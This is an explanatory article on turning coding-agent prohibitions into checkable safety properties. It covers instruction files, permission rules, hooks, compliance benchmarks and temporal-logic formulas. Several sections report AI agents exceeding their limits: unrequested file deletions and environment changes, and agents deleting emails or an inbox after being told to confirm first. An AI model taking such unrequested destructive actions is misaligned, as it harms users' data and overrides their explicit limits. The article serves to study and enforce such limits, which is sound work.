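# Expressing "must never appear" requirements for coding agents as checkable safety properties

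## Coding agents and the prohibitions they are given

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing tool calls in a loop. Each tool call is a request for the harness, an ordinary program around the model, to carry out one action, such as running a shell command or editing a file. The harness runs the calls and returns the results to the model, but it can also refuse a call. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent all work this way.

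People who use coding agents give them tasks and also prohibitions, which state what must never happen. For example, a certain command must not run, a certain import must not exist, or a password must not reach a log. Most developers write their prohibitions in plain English in a file that the model reads, and rely on the model to follow them. Computer scientists have long used a stricter method, in which they write the requirement as a safety property and have a program check the record of what a system did. A safety property is one whose every violation is already visible in some finite beginning of that record. Whether a developer can do the same with a plain-English prohibition for a coding agent depends on what the agent does and where in its work the forbidden thing could appear.

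### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the Codex harness turns that text into actions. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies with a final message.

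Anthropic's documentation includes an example session of the same loop in Claude Code. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model issues a call to run `npm test`, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The model then issues calls to read `auth.ts` and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. Next, the model issues calls to edit `auth.ts` and rerun `npm test`, which passes. Its last reply reports the fix in plain text, and the loop ends. The trace of the session is the ordered record of these actions and their results. This trace contains five tool calls; a larger task can take dozens or hundreds.

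A harness can refuse a model's request before executing it. If the model requests `npm run compile`, for example, the compiler has not yet started, so refusing the call prevents the act altogether. The harness then puts a rejection message where the result would have gone. According to Anthropic, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Because a refusal does not end the session, the harness must also check the next request, which may be a harmless alternative or another way to perform the same act.

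The prompt grows with every pass, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A prohibition typed into the first message can therefore disappear during a long task. Rules that the harness applies are not part of the prompt, so summarizing does not affect them.

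### Instruction files, permission rules and hooks

Lasting prohibitions usually go in an instruction file, a text file in the repository that the agent reads at the start of a session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) lists the common file names, which vary by tool: AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, copilot-instructions.md and .cursor/rules. It also summarizes an earlier survey of 2,300 such files, in which 62.3% covered build and run commands and 67.7% covered architecture, but only 14.5% covered security.

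Tools differ in which files they load. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) says that Copilot's agent reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md as well as GitHub's own formats. As of September 2026, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* tells teams that already have an AGENTS.md to import it into a CLAUDE.md. Codex combines the AGENTS.md files it finds between the repository root and the working directory. By default it stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* suggests raising this limit if instructions are cut short. If a tool skips a file, any "never" in that file does not reach the model. Prohibitions that do reach the model are still only text in a prompt. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration",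 and GitHub cautions that Copilot may not follow custom instructions the same way every time.

Permission rules work differently, because the harness applies them. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool, optionally with a pattern for its input, and specifies whether the harness allows a matching call, asks the user about it, or denies it. The deny rule `Bash(npm run compile *)` blocks `npm run compile` with or without further arguments. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic states that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. OpenAI's *Rules* documents a similar mechanism for Codex. This mechanism, which OpenAI labelled experimental as of May 2026, governs commands that would run outside the sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands.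 The possible decisions are "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden", and the strictest matching rule applies.

For anything a pattern cannot express, developers can write a hook, a program of their own that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. Claude Code and Codex both offer one point before a tool call, PreToolUse, and one after it, PostToolUse. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* follows a single call through the first of these:

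1. The model asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it.
2. Claude Code holds the call and passes the tool's name and the command text to the hook.
3. The hook, a script of a few lines, finds `rm -rf` in the text and prints the decision "deny" with a reason.
4. Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have printed nothing. A hook that prints nothing does not approve the call, which then goes on to the ordinary permission rules. Even if a hook returns an explicit "allow", the deny and ask rules still apply, as Anthropic notes in its account of how Claude Code evaluates permissions.

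A hook that runs after the call can inspect what the call did, for example by running a style checker on a file the agent has just edited. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, it cannot undo side effects. This hardly matters for a badly formatted file, which the agent can edit again, but a password that a command has already sent to another machine cannot be taken back. OpenAI also calls its PreToolUse hook a guardrail rather than a complete boundary, because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. Copilot also has hooks, including policy hooks that administrators install and that, according to GitHub, end users cannot modify.

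### Five prohibitions

Five examples cover most of the kinds of prohibition that developers write.

| Label | Prohibition | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | NEVER use `npm run compile` | a command |
| R2 | Never run tests if there are compilation errors | order and state |
| R3 | The UI layer must not import from the database layer | the structure of the code |
| R4 | Credentials must never appear in logs or commits | data |
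| R5 | Do not use another component's storage keys | the meaning of the code |

R1, R2 and R5 come from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's open-source code editor. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on turning instruction files into executable checks, quotes the relevant lines. The editor is written in TypeScript, which a compiler translates into JavaScript, and JavaScript projects use `npm` to run jobs such as compilation. A background task recompiles the code as files change, and under the instruction file, agents should read that task's output. Running `npm run compile` bypasses this workflow and may trigger an unnecessary full recompilation. Running tests on code that does not compile produces failures unrelated to the bug at hand.

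R3 is Sharma's example of a rule about architecture. The UI layer is the part of a program that draws the user interface. R4 is a general security rule. The hard constraints that Microsoft (2026) recommends stating in instruction files include a similar rule, "Never place customer data in logs".

The five-word version of R5 leaves out the purpose that the original wording specifies. A storage key is the name under which a component saves a piece of data, such as a setting. The Visual Studio Code file forbids using another component's keys "only to make changes to that component", and instructs the agent to come up with a proper API, a published way for one component to make requests of another.

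R1 and R2 both concern commands, but checking R2 requires much more information. A violation of R1 can be detected from a single tool call by checking whether the command is `npm run compile`. No single call can violate R2, because running the tests is normally what a developer wants. If an agent edits a file, sees two errors in the compiler output and runs `npm test` anyway, it violates R2. The same command would have been fine if the output had shown no errors. If the output shows no errors but the agent then edits another file and runs the tests without checking the output again, whether it violates R2 depends on whether the last edit introduced an error, which the trace doesn't show. A check for R2 therefore has to keep track of earlier events, and somebody has to decide what it should do when its latest information is out of date.

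### Where a forbidden thing can appear

A "must never appear" requirement does not specify where the prohibition applies. An agent's work appears in the model's text, commands, individual files, the repository as a whole, and eventually the behaviour of the finished program. Each needs a different check, because a check can only detect violations in its input.

The model's text includes everything it writes to the user, even the closing message. If an agent opens a configuration file and quotes the database password in its summary, it has put a credential where R4 may well forbid it. The harness may also keep a copy. Codex passes its hooks the path of a session transcript when one exists, so a secret that the model repeats can end up in a file that nobody thought of as a log. Searching the text for known secrets is a sensible check for R4, but the same kind of search would be wrong for R1,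 because the sentence "I did not run `npm run compile`" contains the forbidden string without violating the requirement.

R1 and R2 apply to commands, and the harness has the text of each command before it runs. That text may not name everything that will run. For example, if a project's `build` job calls `npm run compile`, the model's request contains only `npm run build`. A developer who wants R1 to cover this case needs to check the programs that start as well as the text the model wrote.

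Some violations are visible in a single file, such as an API key pasted into a configuration file or a line in a UI file that imports a database module. For the import, parsing the file is better than searching its text, because a search can also match an import that is commented out. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code points out that the agent can reach any file through either the built-in file tools or the shell, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. A check that runs only when the agent uses the edit tool will therefore miss a file that a Python script wrote. Checking the files on disk avoids this problem, but it finds the violation only after the write.

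Some violations can't be found by checking each file separately. Suppose a UI file imports a helper module, and the helper imports the database layer, which it is allowed to do. Each import is acceptable on its own, but the UI now depends on the database. The team needs to decide whether R3 covers this, because "import from" could mean a direct import or any chain of imports. If it means any chain, the check needs a graph of which module imports which across the whole repository. R4 has a similar problem with commits. Git, the version-control system, keeps old versions, so a key that one commit adds and the next deletes is still in the history, but a scan of the current files won't find it.

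The logs in R4 extend the requirement furthest beyond the agent's session. For example, an agent adds a line that logs every incoming request with its headers. The line contains no credential, and none passes through the session. A week later, after the trace has ended, a user signs in, the request carries an access token, and the program writes the token to its log. Microsoft's rule about customer data almost entirely concerns violations of this kind, because customer data is not normally in the repository. To catch such a violation, a check must either work out from the code where data can flow or observe the program as it runs.

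R5 fits none of these places neatly. In Sharma's example, an agent has to make user preferences persist between sessions and finds that another component already stores related settings. Code in the settings component then reads and writes `terminal.integrated.fontSize`, a key that belongs to the terminal component. The same string is acceptable in the terminal's own files. A check that compared the first word of the key with the folder containing the code would catch this case, but only because the key includes its owner's name. The check still could not determine the purpose of the access, on which the original wording depends. Sharma concludes that file paths and import graphs are not enough to decide whether such a rule has been broken, and gives the decision to a second language model, whose verdict produces a warning but does not block the change.

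## How well models keep prohibitions they are only told

When R1 appears only in an instruction file, the model might not follow it, whereas the harness enforces a deny rule for the same command. A deny rule's pattern shows which commands it stops, but only measurement can show how often the model follows an instruction.

A model with a high compliance rate per session can still be likely to break a "never" rule over many sessions. Suppose a model avoids a forbidden command in 99% of the sessions where the command would be convenient. If the sessions are independent, the chance of no violations in 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A 99% compliance rate may therefore be unacceptable for a rule about deleting data, though it would be excellent for a style rule.

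### Instructions checked against real commits

In November 2026 Voria and colleagues reported how often agents follow instruction files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of such files from GitHub, along with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while those versions were in force. They used language models to pick out the instructions and write a script for each one to test whether a commit complied. This left 2,053 instructions with both a usable script and at least one relevant commit.

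Mean compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the mean. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% some of the time. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 26.3% had just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. Even among the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, though, agents followed 86.2% either always or never.

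Some of that split probably comes from errors in the scripts. In a hand check of 94 scripts, 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. A typical faulty script was too strict because it treated an example in the instruction as a literal requirement. Many scripts also passed any commit that contained nothing relevant, and the filter meant to remove such commits may have let some through. A faulty script tends to repeat its mistake on every commit, so it can make it look as if agents always or never follow an instruction.

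Compliance averaged 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Each agent worked from different instruction files in different repositories, so the gaps may reflect the instructions as much as the agents.

These figures cover both requirements and prohibitions, but only those that leave evidence in a commit. Voria and colleagues excluded instructions such as "run the linter" because nothing in the files shows whether the agent ran it. They would have excluded R1 and R2 for the same reason. R3 would count as an architecture rule. Mean compliance in that category was 38.2%, but it had only 40 instructions, and its difference from the other categories was not statistically significant.

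### Actions nobody asked for

A commit also omits much of what the agent did before it. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined the whole run in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark from October. They built about 7,400 tasks, many of them from 115 real repositories, in which an agent has to write a function, move or delete a file, or run or test some code. In one type of task, they moved a file from an unrelated repository into a folder and asked the agent to find and remove it. An agent that removed a different file had made an unrequested deletion.

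The benchmark mostly counts actions that the task did not call for, so it measures whether agents stay within the limits of a request. This is related to, but not the same as, obeying a written prohibition. The table gives three of the benchmark's eleven measures for five of the ten combinations of agent and model. The first two columns come from the file-management tasks, and the last comes from the tasks that involve running and testing code.

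| Agent and model | Deleted a file without being asked | Changed an unrelated file | Changed the environment unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 24.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 16.5% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 12.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 28.0% |

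Changes to the environment include installing packages and switching the repository to another version. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether such changes were necessary, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of 200 sampled runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the environment unnecessarily in 11% of runs with the smolagents harness and 53% with OpenHands. Do and colleagues attribute OpenHands' high rate partly to its file tool, which keeps write access even when a task only requires reading.

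With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding written rules to the prompt that told agents to be more careful moved the average rate across all eleven measures from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. These rules were general advice, such as inspecting relevant files first, so a specific ban might do better. Supplying short guidance chosen for each task together with narrower tools, such as one that can edit only the body of a single function, lowered the averages more, to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. OpenHands improved less partly because agents could still make unrequested changes through its ordinary file editor and shell.

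The consequences can be serious. Do and colleagues cite a 2026 Business Insider report in which a founder said the agent in the code editor Cursor had deleted his startup's database.

### Whether negative wording is harder

If naming a forbidden thing makes a model more likely to produce it, developers should avoid writing "never". R1 could become "read the output of the background compile task", which doesn't mention the forbidden command.

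Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested the effect of naming a forbidden word on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The experiment used 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France. Rana first measured the probability that the model would give this answer without any restriction, and called it the semantic pressure, P₀. The same prompt then went to the model with an added instruction not to use that word, and Rana sampled 16 answers to each. The chance p of a violation rose with P₀ roughly as follows:

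p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

According to this curve, the model breaks the ban about 5% of the time when it would be very unlikely to use the word without the ban, and about 45% of the time when it would be almost certain to use it. The measured rates were 5% for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for prompts with P₀ of 0.8 or above. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Rana then looked inside the model for the cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, and the forbidden word becomes likely only in the last six. In those layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each position in the text separately, raise the word's score. Attention, which brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, lowers it slightly by the final layer. When the model broke a ban on a very natural answer, the final layer's feed-forward network raised the word's score more than when the model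 kept such a ban (12.4 against 9.7 in the model's internal scoring units), and attention lowered it less (0.8 against 1.2).

To test whether these layers carry the effect of the ban, Rana replaced their state with the state from the run without the ban. Where the model had kept the ban, this raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38. Where the model had broken it, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had sometimes made the word more likely. Directly comparing the probabilities with and without the ban also showed that naming the word raised its probability in 27% of failures, though it did so in 13% of successes too. In another 40% of failures, the ban reduced the probability, but not by enough. Naming the forbidden thing is therefore a risk in this model, but it does not account for most violations.

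The experiment has no matching positively worded instructions, so it cannot show that models follow "never" less reliably than "always". It also tests a ban that is unusually hard to follow, because forbidding "Paris" leaves no correct one-word answer, whereas R1 leaves the agent a good alternative.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, allows a more direct comparison of prohibitions and requirements. She asked 15 models to write short texts under between one and twelve constraints and checked the results with ordinary programs. When given only one constraint, the models complied 98% of the time, whether they had to avoid a certain word or include certain words. Across all numbers of constraints, they avoided the banned word 90% of the time and included the required words 80% of the time.

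Banning a letter was much harder. Models avoided the letter only about half the time, even when they had no other constraint to meet. This may be because a letter turns up in many ordinary words, so the model has to keep checking throughout the text. However, not every recorded failure was a real attempt that broke the rule. Vasileva sorted all 5,267 of them:

| What happened | Failures | Share |
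|---|---|---|
| The text itself contained the letter | 4,022 | 76% |
| The model refused, and its explanation contained the letter | 989 | 19% |
| The model restated the rule, using the letter | 210 | 4% |
| The checker confused capital and small letters | 46 | 1% |

Refusals affect the failure counts most for some of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but 443 of those failures were refusals. Counting refusals as violations would make GPT-5.2 look worse at avoiding letters than Llama 3.1 70B, whose 485 failures were all real violations. A plain text search for R1's command can also count a refusal as a violation.

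Vasileva also gave the models pairs of contradictory instructions. When one instruction banned digits and the other required numbers, models obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. When one banned a letter and the other required a word containing it, models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. The difficulty of following a rule seems to matter more than whether it is a ban.

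Coding agents show the same pattern. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and judged every applicable rule separately. Failures were concentrated in rules that require action. One likely reason is that an agent can obey many prohibitions by doing nothing, while a requirement adds a step it can omit. High compliance with a prohibition may therefore be weak evidence that the instruction worked, since the agent might not have done the forbidden thing even without it.

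### Rules that go against a model's habits

Huang and colleagues designed their benchmark, published in July 2026, to deal with this problem. They ran tasks without giving the models a rule to see what they would do by default, and used their own judgment where these runs were inconclusive. They could then separately score the rules that oppose the default behaviour.

All 12 models were less accurate on rules that oppose their defaults than on the full set of rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, with 85.9% on all rules and 78.6% on those that oppose its defaults. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% and 77.0%, and StepFun-3.5, the weakest overall, scored 72.1% and 66.2%. The average gap was 5.8 points. About half of all verdicts concern rules that oppose a default, so the gap between those rules and the rest is about twice as large, roughly 12 points. Small differences between models deserve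 little weight because another model, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, but the drop across all 12 models is much harder to explain that way.

In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (April 2026), Tang found a similar gap using pattern checks instead of a judge. Each of the 12 programming tasks had six constraints, including two that Tang chose because they go against what models usually do. In 247 complete runs, models satisfied 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones.

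Two tasks about styling web pages accounted for 36 of the 47 violations. In one, models had to keep the styling in separate files called CSS Modules and failed in 17 of 21 runs. In the other, they were told not to write styles directly into the page's code but did so in 19 of 21 runs. Some of these failures came from a task that also required a single output file, so models could not satisfy both rules.

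In a follow-up, Tang gave Claude Opus eight bans unrelated to styling, such as not using Python's logging module. The model kept seven of them in every run but broke the eighth, a ban on `urllib`, in all nine runs. `urllib` is a standard Python library for working with web addresses, and Tang had told the model to use raw network sockets instead. The model did use sockets to communicate, but it imported `urllib.parse` to split up the address. It may have taken the ban to cover only the networking part of the library. A developer writing R3 must similarly decide how much "import from" covers.

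Tang suggests that positive constraints are easier to follow than negative ones, but did not compare the two wordings of the same rule. The study did compare rules written as full sentences, short phrases and compact tags, and compliance was 97.0%, 96.3% and 97.2% respectively. Changing a rule's format is therefore unlikely to help much when the model has a strong tendency to do the opposite. Asking a model to review the result is unreliable. When Claude Opus's reviews disagreed with the pattern checks, they were too lenient 29 times and too strict 11 times.

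### Long lists of rules and newer models

The instruction files that Voria and colleagues studied contained 24 candidate instructions on average. If an agent follows each of 24 rules 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all 24 only about 62% of the time.

Vasileva's results support multiplying the rates in this way, because failures on different constraints were largely unrelated. With eight constraints, models met each one 41% of the time on average but met all eight in only 5.7% of texts. The chance of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for the strongest model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Many of her constraints were puzzles, such as exact word counts, so these thresholds probably don't apply directly to prohibitions in an instruction file. A ban on a single word remained easy to follow even among many other constraints.

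A model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. When Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times, the improvement was only about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced. This fits the split between instructions that agents always follow and those they never follow. It also makes the earlier calculation for 100 sessions only a rough guide, because an agent may keep a rule in every session or break it whenever a certain situation comes up.

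Newer models do better. All of them received the same prompts from Vasileva, so their real violations of the letter ban are comparable:

| Developer | Model | Real violations of the letter ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 34 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 235 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 |

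The low counts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro partly reflect their many refusals, but GPT-5.5 also refused much less often, with 50 refusals among its failures. The gap for rules that oppose a model's habits has not closed in the same way. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the largest gaps of any model, 7.3 points, even though it scored best on those rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with stronger models, which probably make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show how much better the new models keep prohibitions.

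### Rules lost when a conversation is summarized

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that she had told her AI assistant to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can act on a user's accounts and files. The incident, reported by Business Insider, led Wang, Zhang and colleagues to test whether summarizing a long conversation could cause this kind of failure, in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026).

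In one experiment, an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had instructions to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The conversation grew to about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and the harness then replaced it with a summary. A scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

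The summary dropped the prohibition in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), and in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the prohibition (8%). In a separate condition, the user repeated the rule in the first message after the summary, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. This may be because a summary can also distort the task. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

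Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and tested several ways of shortening the transcripts. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, using the long coding-agent sessions that resolved those issues. No shortening method preserved more than 28.6% of these constraints.

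Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive. Calling it an important constraint raised its survival rate from 9% to 22% in one configuration, and repeating it or stating it later in the conversation usually helped too. Conversation length mattered more, with survival reaching about 90% in tool-using sessions of only 10,000 tokens.

A more reliable remedy is to store the constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, copy any constraint in each user message into a list, which the harness then attached to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. To test compliance, they asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which broke the rule. The share of correct choices rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. The list covers only what users type, so a prohibition that the agent finds in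 a file while working would have to be handled separately.

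## When a prohibition is a safety property

A model may fail to follow a prohibition even if every summary preserves it. A program outside the model can check the prohibition instead, provided someone first states exactly which sessions violate it. The vocabulary for such statements comes from research on concurrent programs, whose steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

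Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his example, one process adds messages to a buffer that holds at most b messages, and another removes them. The requirement that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer is a safety property, whereas a requirement that a program eventually terminates is a liveness property. A ban on tab characters is as much a safety property as a ban on deleting a database, because the definition doesn't depend on how much harm a violation does.

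To prove a safety property, Lamport used an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every step. In the buffer example, the number of messages n must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The proof shows, in outline, that the program starts in an acceptable state and that no step of either process can take it from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. Nobody can prove the second part for a language model, because no flowchart fixes which tool calls it will issue. A gate that allows or refuses each call before it takes effect can enforce that part instead. If the condition holds at the start and the gate refuses every call that would break it, the condition holds for the whole session.

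In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined safety and liveness. They modelled a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends. A property is the set of runs that a requirement allows. For a coding agent, the sequence is the trace, and each position can hold one tool call and its result. A property accepts or rejects each trace on its own, so a requirement that compares several possible runs, as some bans on leaking information do, is not a property in this sense.

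The definitions are as follows:

- A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning α such that αβ violates it for every continuation β.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies it.

The finite beginning α in the definition of safety is called a bad prefix. Suppose an agent reads `auth.ts`, edits it and runs `npm run compile`. These three calls form a bad prefix for R1, the ban on that command, because nothing the agent does afterwards can make the session compliant. The first two calls alone are not a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes.

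Alpern and Schneider require the bad thing that a safety property forbids to be irremediable and to happen at an identifiable point. Irremediable means that no later action can undo the violation in the trace, even if the files are easy to fix. For example, an agent might add a database import to a UI file and remove it two calls later, before committing. The session has permanently violated R3 if the rule applies after every call, but not if it applies only to commits. A developer who doesn't mind a temporary import should therefore write the rule about commits.

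Many requirements mix the two kinds. "Get approval, and delete nothing before you have it" contains a safety property (no deletion before approval) and a liveness property (approval eventually comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the argument also works with bad prefixes:

1. Let A be any property, and let C be the set of traces that contain no bad prefix for A. C is a safety property, because a trace outside C contains a bad prefix and so does every continuation of that prefix.
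2. Let L contain every trace in A and every trace outside C. A trace that is in both C and L must be in A, and every trace in A is in both. A is therefore the intersection of C and L.
3. L is a liveness property. If some continuation of a finite trace α satisfies A, that continuation is in L. If none does, α is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L.

A developer can split any requirement about single traces into a part that some finite trace can violate and a part that no finite trace can. Requiring several safety properties at once gives another safety property, so a list of prohibitions is a safety property if each prohibition is one.

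### Temporal formulas for R1 and R2

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977, is a notation for statements about order in time. A formula starts from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a position in the trace. It combines them with the usual logical symbols (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and with temporal operators:

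| Formula | Name | When it is true at a position |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at the next position |
| G p | always | p is true here and at every later position |
| F p | eventually | p is true here or at some later position |
| p U q | until | q is true here or later, and p is true at every position from here until just before that |
| p W q | weak until | either p U q is true, or p is true here and at every later position |
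| p S q | since | q is true here or was true earlier, and p has been true at every position after that, including this one |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. U and W differ only when q never happens. In that case, p U q is false, but p W q is true if p always holds.

R1 is the formula

G ¬compile

where `compile` is true at a position if the call there runs `npm run compile`. The formula means that at every position, the call does not run this command.

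R2, "Never run tests if there are compilation errors", depends on earlier calls and so needs the past operator S:

G(test → (¬edit S build_ok))

Here `test` is true when a call runs the tests, and `edit` is true when a call changes a source file. `build_ok` is true when a call reads compiler output that contains no errors. The part in the inner brackets means the agent has seen an error-free build and has not edited a source file since. The whole formula requires this whenever the agent runs the tests.

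The formula also makes it a violation to run the tests after an unchecked edit, even if the edit introduced no error. A gate that enforces the formula will therefore block some harmless test runs, but the agent can usually clear the block by reading the compiler's output again. However, if the agent sees a clean build, then reads the output again and finds errors without editing in between, the formula still lets it run the tests. This could happen if the background compiler was slow to process an earlier edit. Replacing ¬edit with ¬(edit ∨ build_fail), where `build_fail` is true when the output shows errors, closes this gap.

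R2 can also be written with operators that only look forward, but it then needs two parts:

(¬test W build_ok) ∧ G(edit → (¬test W build_ok))

The agent may not run the tests before its first clean build, nor between any edit and the next clean build. This is equivalent to the version with S but harder to read. The version with S is also written as G followed by a formula about only the present and past. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, cite a 1992 proof that every safety property LTL can express can be written this way, so a program can judge each call using only what has happened so far. De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, recommend writing rules with past operators from the start, because such rules have an exponential advantage when software turns them into checkers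 and translating between past and future formulas takes a lot of computation.

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but an agent's session ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies LTLf, which applies the same operators to finite traces. "Always" then means "until the end of the trace", and X p is false at the last position because there is no next one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that uses LTLf for rules about agents. Each of the agent's actions takes up one position, and the tool's result is added to that position when it arrives. X therefore refers to the agent's next action, not to the result of the current one.

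### The absence pattern and its scopes

Few developers want to write such formulas from scratch. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 formal requirements from at least 35 sources, in areas such as avionics, databases and communication protocols, and found that 92% matched one of a small number of patterns. About ten were clearly wrong as written, which is a good reason to start from a pattern.

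The template for prohibitions is the absence pattern, which the catalogue page *Absence Property Pattern* also calls "Never". This pattern states that P does not occur within a scope (a particular part of the run). The formulas below come from the same group's page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*. P, Q and R stand for any predicates, and this R is unrelated to the labels R1 to R5.

| Scope | Formula | Example |
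|---|---|---|
| Always | G ¬P | Never run `npm run compile` |
| Before R | F R → (¬P U R) | Before the first commit, never edit a test |
| After Q | G(Q → G ¬P) | After asking for a review, never rewrite the branch's history |
| Between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)) | Between starting and finishing a database migration, never edit the schema |
| After Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)) | After a test failure, never commit until the tests pass |

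Scopes matter more for prohibitions than for most other requirements. In the survey, 44 of the 85 absence requirements (about half) applied to only part of the run, compared with about 20% of all requirements.

The scopes also differ in when a violation becomes final. Dwyer and colleagues treat a scope as optional, so a trace that never reaches R satisfies a "before R" rule whatever else it contains. Suppose the rule is "Before the first commit, never edit a test", and the agent edits a test on its third call. The trace is not yet a bad prefix, because the session could still end without a commit. A commit on the eighth call would complete the violation, so a gate that enforces the formula exactly allows the edit and blocks the commit. It must also block every later commit in the session, even if the agent undoes the edit, because the trace still contains the edit.

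Most developers who write such a rule probably want the gate to stop the edit, so they need ¬P W R, which forbids P until R happens, even if R never does. The "between" scope has the same problem, with worse consequences. If an agent edits the schema during a migration, the violation becomes final only when the migration finishes. An exact gate would allow the edit and then refuse the call that finishes the migration, leaving the database half converted. The "after Q until R" scope avoids this because it applies whether or not R happens.

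In these formulas, a scope includes the position where it opens but not the one where it closes. This can matter when a single shell command does two things. Suppose the tests have failed, and the agent then runs `npm test && git commit`, which commits only if the tests pass. The pass and the commit share a position, which is outside the scope, so the trace satisfies the rule. But if the tests pass, `git commit && npm test` produces the same predicates at the same position, even though the commit came first. The formula gives both commands the same result unless the harness records each part of the command as its own position.

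### Prohibitions that are hard to classify

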